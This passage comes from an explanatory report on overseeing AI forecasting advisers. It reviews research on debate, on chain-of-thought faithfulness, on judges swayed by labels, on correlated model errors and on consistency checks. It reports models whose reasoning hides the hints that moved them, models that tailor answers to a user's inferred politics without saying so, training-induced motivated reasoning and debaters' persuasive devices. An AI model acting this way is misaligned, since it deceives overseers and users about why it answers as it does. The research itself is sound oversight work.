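If one-sided explanations mislead readers, one remedy is to let a second AI argue back. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Some early experiments were encouraging. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about a long text that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consulting one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.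 Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in a similar set-up, and their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate.

In both experiments the text contained the answer, and debaters could show the judge verified quotations from it, so an honest debater could win by finding the right passage. Results have been weaker without that advantage. Two studies from 2022 found that short debates did not help readers, and a 2024 study found no consistent gain over answering directly when the debaters had no information the judge lacked.

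Two experiments from October 2026 tested debate on people again. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on statements about little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending the right or the wrong answer, went from 51.3% to 48.8% correct and became more confident.

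The debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was only about nine points above the other group's, a gap that could easily be due to chance with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. The improvement within the debate group is firmer evidence. Combining several people's verdicts, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

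The other experiment is less encouraging. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one AI used a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy, or repeated appeals to facts from its opening speech. Both AIs were told to stick to the facts of the story.

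The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The data could not show whether any one device worked better than the others. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. But a developer who trained a model to win debates would also be selecting for devices that sway judges.

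The 88 people who correctly identified which side used the rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no more accurate about the culprit. People who knew the device or had experience judging debates were not reliably less swayed by it.

Overall, participants found the culprit about 52% of the time, and they did no better in debates without a device. The task was deliberately hard, because the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Among the 242 people whose written reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 72% in the easiest story to 29% in the hardest.

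In the story of a stolen necklace, the decisive clue was a set of heel marks in the carpet. Of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, 29 named the culprit. Many of the others noticed that an innocent colonel had large pockets and decided that he could have hidden the necklace there. Of the 13 who relied mainly on opportunity, only two were right. But physical evidence gave no advantage in the story of a missing quarterback, and people rarely cited it in the two hardest stories.

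Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two easiest stories and second in the two hardest, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

The two experiments had different results for confident judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. In the detective study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. An official who feels sure after reading both sides therefore can't assume that this makes them more likely to be right.

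### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges often knew the answer already, so a debate had more room to confuse them than to inform them.

Shared bias did the clearest damage in panels of identical models. The researchers told some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief and others to start from a true one, then let them discuss the debate in groups of three or seven. When most judges in a group held the false belief, the group usually voted for the wrong answer, and groups of seven did no better than groups of three. In groups of three, judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who were alone in holding the wrong one.

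Panels that mixed different models reversed this pattern. In groups of seven, a minority with the right answer gave it up 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for a minority with the wrong answer. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a ministry that asks seven copies of one model to review a memo should not treat their agreement as seven separate opinions.

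### From checkable answers to forecasts

The researchers could identify errors because most of these tasks had answers they could check. Oskamp had the rest of the young man's life story, Brenner and colleagues had the jurors' votes, and the exam questions, images, texts and detective stories all had known answers. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements without having specialists verify them, so a few of their answers may be wrong. The experiments on citations and political persuasion measured trust and attitudes instead of accuracy. Only Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters and Tetlock's experts judged real future events, and there the researchers tested whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. Inconsistent probabilities show that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but not which forecast is wrong.

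None of these experiments compared the accuracy of the same readers' forecasts with and without an AI's rationale, so applying the results to the ministry requires an inference. In the image study, an AI judge could see from the picture that an answer was wrong, and explanations still made it more lenient. An official reading a forecast about 2029 has nothing comparable to check it against. A judge with the same criterion as the average AI judge but no ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones ($d'$ of zero) would accept about 68% of forecasts without an explanation and 80% with one, and the extra forecasts it accepted would be no more accurate than the rest.

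The professionals in Istanbul forecast for a living, yet their estimates were three times as high when a scenario included one added detail. This is some evidence against the possibility that readers are more careful with forecasts because they know the future is uncertain.

Debate should also be somewhat less effective here. It worked best where one side could quote a passage that settled the question, and nothing written in 2026 settles who will govern in 2029. An opposing adviser could still point out facts that a one-sided memo omits, such as the court ruling against the opposition leader, but could not settle which probability the evidence supports. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when both sides make only true statements, their framing of the evidence can shape how a judge interprets it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*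 (2026) recommends having the AIs reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. Two advisers might find that they mainly disagree about whether the cabinet split will force an early election, which the official can at least investigate separately.

The official can also adapt the instruction to answer first by writing down one probability before opening the memo and another after reading it, with a list of the new facts that justify the change. Suppose the first probability is 35% and the second is 60%, but the listed facts justify only 38%. If 38% is right, giving 60% instead worsens the expected Brier score by (0.60 − 0.38)², or about 0.05. That is more than the gap between the base rate's score of 0.21 and the best forecasters' 0.19 in the earlier example.

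## Tests of whether an AI's stated reasoning produced its answer

An official can list the facts that justify a change of mind and still not know whether they influenced the adviser's 85%. The adviser might have learned from a file that the minister expects the government to fall, settled on a high number, and then written nine pages about polls and the cabinet. A memo that led to the number can be word for word the same as one that merely justifies it, so researchers can't tell which it is by reading more closely and have to change something and see what happens.

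### Planting a cue

The most common test uses a *cue*, a detail that should not affect the answer:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a note that a professor favours option B, or worked examples in which the right answer is always option A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace in those cases mentions the cue.

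If the trace defends option B with arguments about the subject and never mentions the professor, researchers count it as unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to an online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their chain of thought (CoT), the usual name for a model's step-by-step reasoning.

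In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried hints on newer models trained to reason at length before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarizes the same study but gives a range of 1% to 20%. Acknowledgment depends heavily on the kind of hint, which may explain the gap.

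Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to please the user and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. The rates vary so much between models that a ministry can't assume a figure for one applies to the model it uses.

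These rates may make the traces look slightly worse than they are, because models sometimes change their answers for no reason. Suppose a model switches to option B in 12% of cases with the hint, but would have done so in 3% of cases anyway. A quarter of the switches are then unrelated to the hint, so a perfectly faithful model would mention the hint in only 75% of the switches.

A planted hint is also artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviour in 15 leading models without planting anything. They asked each model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. The errors varied with the wording of the question, which suggests that the wording had tilted the model towards yes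 or no before it began its argument. The models might instead have recalled different facts each time, but the researchers found several reasons to doubt that this explained all the errors. The rates of contradictory answers were fairly low.

The ministry could run this test in an afternoon by asking for the probability that the government falls by the end of 2029 and, in a fresh session, for the probability that it survives. If the answers are 85% and 40%, the wording of the question has affected at least one of them, and a reader is unlikely to learn this from either memo.

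### Preferences found in emails

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them material that revealed a user's opinions but wasn't meant as instructions. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the accompanying material showed that the user was liberal or conservative. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from raw emails or browsing history. The material came either in the user's message or through a tool, as a search result would.

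The researchers checked whether each trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, not just a mention of the cue, because a model can mention the user's politics once and then argue for the matching side as if on the merits. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the preference came through a tool and when they had to infer it. The share of cases in which the answer matched the preference but the trace recorded no decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages. Some of those matches must be coincidences, because each question had only two sides, but coincidence doesn't explain the gap between tools and messages, because the text was identical in both.

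Seeing the traces did little to help an automated reader identify tailored answers. Given one tailored answer and one that was not, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the trace to the final answer improved this by one or two points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool. Telling the models to attribute every piece of information to its source didn't reliably help either. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for messages.

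### Taking articles away from a forecaster

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran the test closest to the ministry's problem. They gave Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast, 354 questions with news articles. They removed one article at a time and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed together.

Of 1,303 article removals, 460 moved the stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs with all the articles. Across all removals, the rank correlation between the size of the change in the forecast and the size of the change in the reasoning was only 0.22. On this evidence, readers who judge an article's importance from the stated reasoning will often be wrong.

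But the 23% is probably too high. The researchers averaged only three runs per version. If single runs vary by eight points (an invented figure), the difference between two such averages typically varies by about 6.5 points by chance, so some of the 460 changes may have been random, with no cause that could appear in the trace. The researchers also compared the reasoning by its words and characters, which could miss a small edit that reverses the meaning. To find out whether its memo's paragraph on inflation mattered, a ministry could delete the inflation data and rerun the adviser, but with the same variation it would need about 20 runs of each version to detect a five-point effect.

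### How strongly the model already favoured an answer

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) examines when a model's reasoning follows from the evidence and when it follows from an answer the model already favoured. It tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, mostly about everyday knowledge.

To measure what a model "believed" beforehand, they calculated the probability it gave to each option when it had to answer without reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by how unevenly the model spread those probabilities, using normalised entropy:

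$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \ln P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $P_i$ is the probability of option $i$. $H$ is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one option and 1 when it assigns every option the same probability. With two options, a 97% preference gives 0.19, an 85% preference gives 0.61 and an even split gives 1.

The researchers then split the process into two stages. In the first, the model writes a rationale, and four other models read it and vote on which answer it supports. In the second, the original model reads its rationale and answers, and the researchers check whether it picks the answer the rationale supports.

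In the first stage, strong beliefs led to shorter rationales that spent more of their length explaining the favoured answer, gave fewer reasons against the alternatives, and usually supported the answer the model had preferred from the start. Reasoning rarely corrected a model's confident errors.

At the second stage, a model with no clear favourite was more likely to give a final answer that differed from the one its rationale supported. Wan and colleagues call this mismatch unfaithfulness, a narrower use of the word than in the cue tests, where a trace is unfaithful if it leaves out an influence. Some mismatches might come from rationales that were too ambiguous for the four voting models to classify reliably.

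Weak beliefs also made models easier to persuade. In a further experiment, one model had to answer using another model's rationale for an answer that differed from the first model's own. The table shows how often the first model followed the rationale.

| Questions | Writer → answerer | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral → OLMo | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
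| Common sense | OLMo → Mistral | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral → OLMo | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | OLMo → Mistral | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

When a model's belief is weak, its written argument influences its answer more, but the answer is also more likely to depart from the argument. The two agree when the belief is strong, partly because the model wrote the argument to fit that belief. Agreement between an AI's memo and its number is therefore less reassuring than it was for the tournament's volunteers, among whom it was one of the best signs of an accurate forecast.

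A model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if the model reaches the same answer without it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer was already fixed, and pointed out that reasoning written after a conclusion can still give the real reasons for it.

### Do forecasts behave like weak beliefs?

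In a near-chance domain, nearly all of an ideal forecaster's beliefs would be weak. In the earlier example, with a base rate of 50% and 2% of the variation predictable, most ideal probabilities lie between 43% and 57%, where $H$ is above 0.98. If the results of Wan and colleagues carried over directly, an AI's political forecasts would often depart from its own memos, and a well-written memo would easily change the forecast.

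$H$ measures how uncertain the event is, but not how firmly the model holds its probability. A model that answers 50% whatever it reads has the weakest possible belief by this measure, even though its forecast never changes. For forecasts, it would be better to measure how much the probability moves between runs and when the evidence changes.

The other difficulty is that models are often overconfident about the future. When Eternis-Forecaster 8B gave a confidence of 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues also tested a larger version, with 32 billion parameters, without any reasoning. On 67% of the main set of questions, it gave the same answer that it usually gave after reasoning, and its average confidence on each question was closely correlated between the two conditions (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

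They sorted 302 questions into thirds by how widely the model spread its initial probabilities over possible answers, a measure close to the one Wan and colleagues used.

| Initial belief | Right without reasoning | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| Weak | 9% | 13% |

Reasoning helped slightly more where the initial belief was not strong (four points rather than two), but with about 100 questions in each group, that difference could easily be luck. Where the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 72%. The right answer was usually not among the candidates the model had considered, so the model lacked information that reasoning could not supply. These questions asked for a name or a place, such as the court where a hearing would be held, so "weak" here means many possible answers,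 not a probability near 50%.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket with a different method. A rational forecaster can't predict which way their own belief will move next, because if they could, they would already have moved it. He and colleagues had a judge model rate the belief that a trace expressed at each step, then fitted

$$\Delta b = M \times b_{\text{prior}} + \text{constant}$$

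where $\Delta b$ is the change in belief. $M$ should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further relative to low ones, whatever the evidence. The average for step-by-step reasoning was 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions about values. An $M$ of 0.037 looks tiny, but if it applied at each of ten steps, a 40-point gap between two starting beliefs would grow to about 57 points.

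Set-ups with more drift also had worse Brier scores. But some of them used prompts that told the model to stick to its first view, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm ordinary drift does. A trace may also sound more certain near its end just because that is how people write conclusions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, He and colleagues found no significant drift for any model or prompt.

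Results from 2026 are mixed. *DERELAB*, a benchmark of reasoning whose conclusions new facts can overturn, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, but an extended thinking mode suppressed it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found no such entrenchment in models given a stream of experimental data. The first results overwrote most of the models' initial beliefs.

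The ministry's adviser will get no stream of results about 2029, so it will have less to correct its first impression. No one has yet tested whether AI forecasts depart from their own rationales more often when beliefs are weak. The forecasting evidence raises a different concern, that the number is mostly fixed before the reasoning begins. The official can check this by asking the adviser several times for a probability without the memo. If it says 84% without the memo and 85% with it, writing nine pages of reasons has barely changed the forecast.

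### AI judges that fit their reasons to a label

The reasons given by a program that screens memos for the ministry can be just as unreliable. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries and explain their preferences. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so there was no real difference to judge. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program.

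The researchers first showed the judging models two summaries with their labels swapped, then revealed the correct labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed, by a reported 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. That is implausibly large for two short texts about the same summaries, so the finding that the explanations changed is more believable than the size of the change. In Mistral-7B, about 43% of these explanations leaned towards the language of the label, but in three of the five models the share was 10% or less.

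Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding did not help. They still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts, and padding or a confident tone swayed them more than it swayed judges with the ordinary prompt. A stricter procedure reduced reversals to between 5% and 22%. The judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone.

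Judges calling more pairs a tie might explain part of that improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Without labels, judges using the four criteria also declared ties in 71% to 84% of cases, and they still reversed most of their verdicts once they saw the labels. The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries. Even so, a ministry could easily have its screener record the evidence for and against a fall before it sees the adviser's 85% or the name of the company that built the adviser.

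Training can make this problem worse. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that training can produce motivated reasoning that some automated readers accept.

### When the written steps do the work

The cue tests set a high standard, and METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that most safety work doesn't need traces to meet it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats the trace as a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, and asks whether the trace contains enough information to monitor the model in practice. Its experiments suggest that it might. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that some traces that seem unfaithful are only incomplete. A trace that leaves out one influence may still describe the others correctly, as a person's explanation of a decision usually does.

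Written steps matter most when a model can't reach the answer without them. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, reasoning raised OLMo's accuracy on algebra problems from 24% to 53%, so the text must have affected many of the answers. On common-sense questions, Mistral did slightly worse with reasoning than without it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that five models mostly used the same internal concepts whether they reasoned or answered directly. Removing these shared concepts made the answer less likely, by an amount that varied across the models' layers. However, the written reasoning did not always mention the important concepts.

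Traces can also expose bad judgment. When Sarfati and colleagues inserted one fabricated article into each of 489 forecasting questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81% of them, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. An official who read the traces that cited the article could have looked for its source and rejected the forecast.

A problem can be hard because it takes many steps or because necessary knowledge is missing, and reasoning traces are much more useful for the first kind. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Unfaithful traces were more common on questions that required factual or biological knowledge than on logic and mathematics. A few parts of forecasting a government's fall take many steps, such as counting comparable governments and working out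 an annual rate, and the trace is probably a good record of those. But moving from that base rate to 85% depends mostly on knowledge that nobody has.

### Faithful and wrong, unfaithful and right

Shen and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was correct.

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The traces were faithful for 77% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so a faithful trace was some evidence that the answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Some of that link may come from the labelling. The specialists couldn't see inside the models, so they relied on signs such as skipped steps and contradictions, which are also signs of poor reasoning.

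The link between faithfulness and accuracy can't be nearly as strong where outcomes are close to chance. In the field where even an ideal forecaster picks the right side only 57% of the time, suppose, generously, that every faithful trace comes from such a forecaster, every unfaithful one accompanies a coin flip, and half of all traces are faithful. Faithful traces would then accompany 53% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.15. An overseer who could detect faithfulness perfectly would still learn very little about which forecasts to believe.

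The fabricated articles show that an adviser can faithfully report what moved its forecast even when that information is false. An unfaithful adviser can also be right, for example if it copies a good market price but gives other reasons. If the ministry established that the cabinet split did move its adviser from 60% to 85%, the official would know which claim to investigate, but that finding would not make cabinet splits any better at predicting the fall of governments.

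## Studies of what an overseer can use besides the rationale

The official can judge whether to believe the 85% without finding out what produced it. The adviser may have a record of earlier forecasts, and other forecasters can answer the same question. The official can also check whether the adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other, or ask it to argue the other side.

### How many resolved questions make a track record

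Suppose 30% of governments fall within some period. A slightly skilled forecaster sorts countries into two equal groups and correctly gives the governments in one group a 40% chance of falling and those in the other 20%. A guesser uses the same two figures but assigns them at random. A forecaster who always answers 30% scores 0.21. On average, the skilled forecaster scores 0.20 and the guesser scores 0.22.

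Luck easily hides a gap that small. On a single question, the skilled forecaster's lead over the base rate typically varies by about 0.089, nine times its average of 0.01. The number of independent questions needed for the expected lead to reach two standard errors is

$$N = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.089}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

Even with 320 questions, the skilled forecaster has only an even chance of showing a lead that large. An 80% chance takes about 650.

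An official doesn't need to wait for that much proof, because a likelihood ratio builds up gradually. The table shows how often each forecaster would beat the base rate over a whole record.

| Resolved questions | Skilled forecaster beats the base rate | Guesser beats the base rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 79% | 22% | 3.6 |
| 150 | 91% | 9% | 10 |
| 350 | 98% | 2% | 48 |

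If the official initially gives the adviser a 10% chance of being the skilled one, a winning record over 50 questions raises that to 28%, and one over 350 questions raises it to 84%. Even a winning record over ten questions is slightly stronger evidence than a good rationale with a ratio of 1.5.

Real forecasters can also be hard to tell apart by their scores. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had 15 models forecast next-day share returns on 100 occasions, with 14 overlapping questions each time. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different scores.

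Track records have other weaknesses. A developer may replace the model behind an adviser every few months, and the new model starts with no record. The ministry also needs a record of three-year forecasts, which takes at least three years to collect.

"Past-casting" could shorten the wait. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes training models only on data from before some date and scoring their forecasts of what happened next. A model whose data ended in 2022 could forecast which governments would fall by the end of 2025. Dating the data reliably is hard because websites update old articles, which can then reveal later events. The ministry would also be testing a method on an older model, and its current adviser might use that method better or worse.

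### Why thirty copies are not thirty opinions

Asking more forecasters helps when their errors differ, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The earlier formula for correlated bets also applies to forecasts. Averaging thirty forecasts cuts the variance of the error by about 97% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by less than 10% if their correlation is 0.9.

Copies of one model are close to the second case. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked each of 15 models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, repeating each question about 350 times. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. The error of a team of thirty was typically 1.7% lower than that of a single answer.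 If the answers had been unbiased on each question, it would have been 74% to 79% lower.

On any given question, the copies' answers varied independently around the model's average answer, but that average was wrong. Running the ministry's adviser thirty times would therefore give a good estimate of what the adviser tends to answer, but almost no new information about the government.

Three rounds of debate among the copies narrowed the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged, so they looked more reliable than they were. An official who watched thirty copies converge on 85% would probably be falsely reassured.

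Using different models helped a little. Errors from two different models had a correlation of about 0.59. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies. But Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model. The models were small, and they estimated quantities rather than forecasting events.

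*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison with the majority vote favors the best model, since the researchers needed the answer key to identify it, and an overseer without a track record to consult couldn't tell which model to trust.

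Using better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. For forecasting, though, the right mixture of models does seem to help. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined models' forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and the best combinations used models that were both accurate and different from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models.

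The ministry could also give each copy different evidence, so that one reads the polls and another reads the court records. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proves that this reduces the error of the average forecast if each document adds its own independent error. That assumption is strong for politics. A copy that reads only the polls can't account for a court ruling that has made them irrelevant.

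Human analysts may not be independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a new form of social influence on forecasters, in which many people privately consult the same AI. If five analysts at the ministry have each asked the same adviser, the official may get the adviser's 85% from all five. The official would avoid this by collecting the analysts' own probabilities before they consult the adviser.

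### Probabilities that have to fit together

Asking separately for the chances of a fall and of survival, as suggested earlier, can reveal an error years before the outcome is known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten tests. Each takes a question, generates logically related ones, asks the forecaster about each separately and measures how badly the answers conflict. Their main measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities, whatever happened. For a probability $p$ of an event and $q$ of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

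$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This is zero when $p + q = 1$. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 as a failure, roughly the value for answers of 50% and 60%. Answers of 85% and 40% give 0.084.

They then compared consistency with accuracy across several 2024 models, using questions from forecasting platforms and others generated from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that broke the rule more badly also had worse Brier scores.

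| Test | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) matches its average over whether B happens | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general-knowledge exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The test of conditional probabilities was an impressive guide, but the combined score was only slightly better than an ordinary exam. Some of the correlation exists because better models do better at both tasks. There were also few forecasters, so a different set could change the figures a lot.

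Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship in their share forecasts, where models' rankings by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models and clearly differed in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while accuracy clearly differed in only 32. Consistency checks can therefore distinguish forecasters with much less data than a track record requires, which is useful in a field where everyone's accuracy is similar. Some of the models might have seen the outcomes in training, though, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

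More context sometimes made the forecasts less consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar gave their main test model the company's name and a recent headline, inconsistency rose considerably, and irrelevant details could raise it tenfold. The details that fill an adviser's memo may therefore have made the adviser's forecasts less consistent.

An official who wants to test the 85% should also ask each question in a fresh session, because a model that has its earlier answers in the chat can make the next one fit them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related questions to three models, both in separate chats and in a single chat. In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule and model. When the questions shared a chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one out of 30. The same effect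 may explain why Yang and colleagues found that most models were highly consistent about the possible outcomes of a single event.

Suppose the adviser, in three such sessions, puts the chance of an early election at 50%, the chance that the government falls if there is one at 90%, and the chance that it falls otherwise at 40%. Those answers imply

$$0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 65\%$$

and not 85%. This is the third test in the table, which was a poor guide to which forecasters were accurate. Failing it wouldn't show that the adviser is worse than its rivals, but it would show that at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

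Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the tests. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using such tests to train models, but stresses that consistent beliefs can still be terrible. An adviser that puts the chance of a fall at 85% and of survival at 15% is consistent even if the right figure is 30%.

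Developers could also train a model to pass consistency checks without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove conflicts. It became more consistent on the rules they had used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Overseers can use these now to find contradictions, but they won't know whether the most consistent forecasters are also the most accurate that far ahead until the questions resolve.

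### Asking for the opposite case

The official can ask the same adviser in a fresh session to make its best case that the government will survive. Both requests should specify the same length and allow access to the same sources, and whoever compares the memos shouldn't know which matches the adviser's forecast. If the two memos are equally good, the quality of the first is not evidence that the government will fall.

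The evidence for this test is indirect. Debate experiments in which readers judge two opposing cases have had mixed results, and they don't measure whether a gap in quality between the cases predicts the outcome of a forecast. Forethought proposes measuring "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how well an AI can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything. It cites one evaluation in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at arguing for the truth. That is encouraging, but if those claims were already settled, the models may have known the answers, which isn't possible for a forecast such as who will govern in 2029.

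A ministry could measure the test's value on past questions. If the better memo supported the right answer on 110 of 200 questions, the likelihood ratio would be about 110/90, or 1.2. Luck typically moves the count by seven, so even that small edge might be chance. An edge of that size would need about 400 questions to reach two standard errors. The ministry should also report the results separately for governments that fell and governments that survived, because a test that always favored the case for survival would score well whenever most governments survived.

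A gap in quality can also be misleading. If the adviser already predicts that the government will fall, it may write a weaker case for survival, and the gap would then only reflect the 85% the official has already seen. A second model would be a useful check.

The opposing memo, as in a debate, may be most useful for the facts the first memo left out, regardless of which is better written.

### Rewarding good reasons or good results

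An organisation can judge its forecasters on their reasoning or their accuracy. Earlier laboratory research had suggested that making people answer for outcomes harms their judgment. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested this over a much longer period by randomly assigning more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither.

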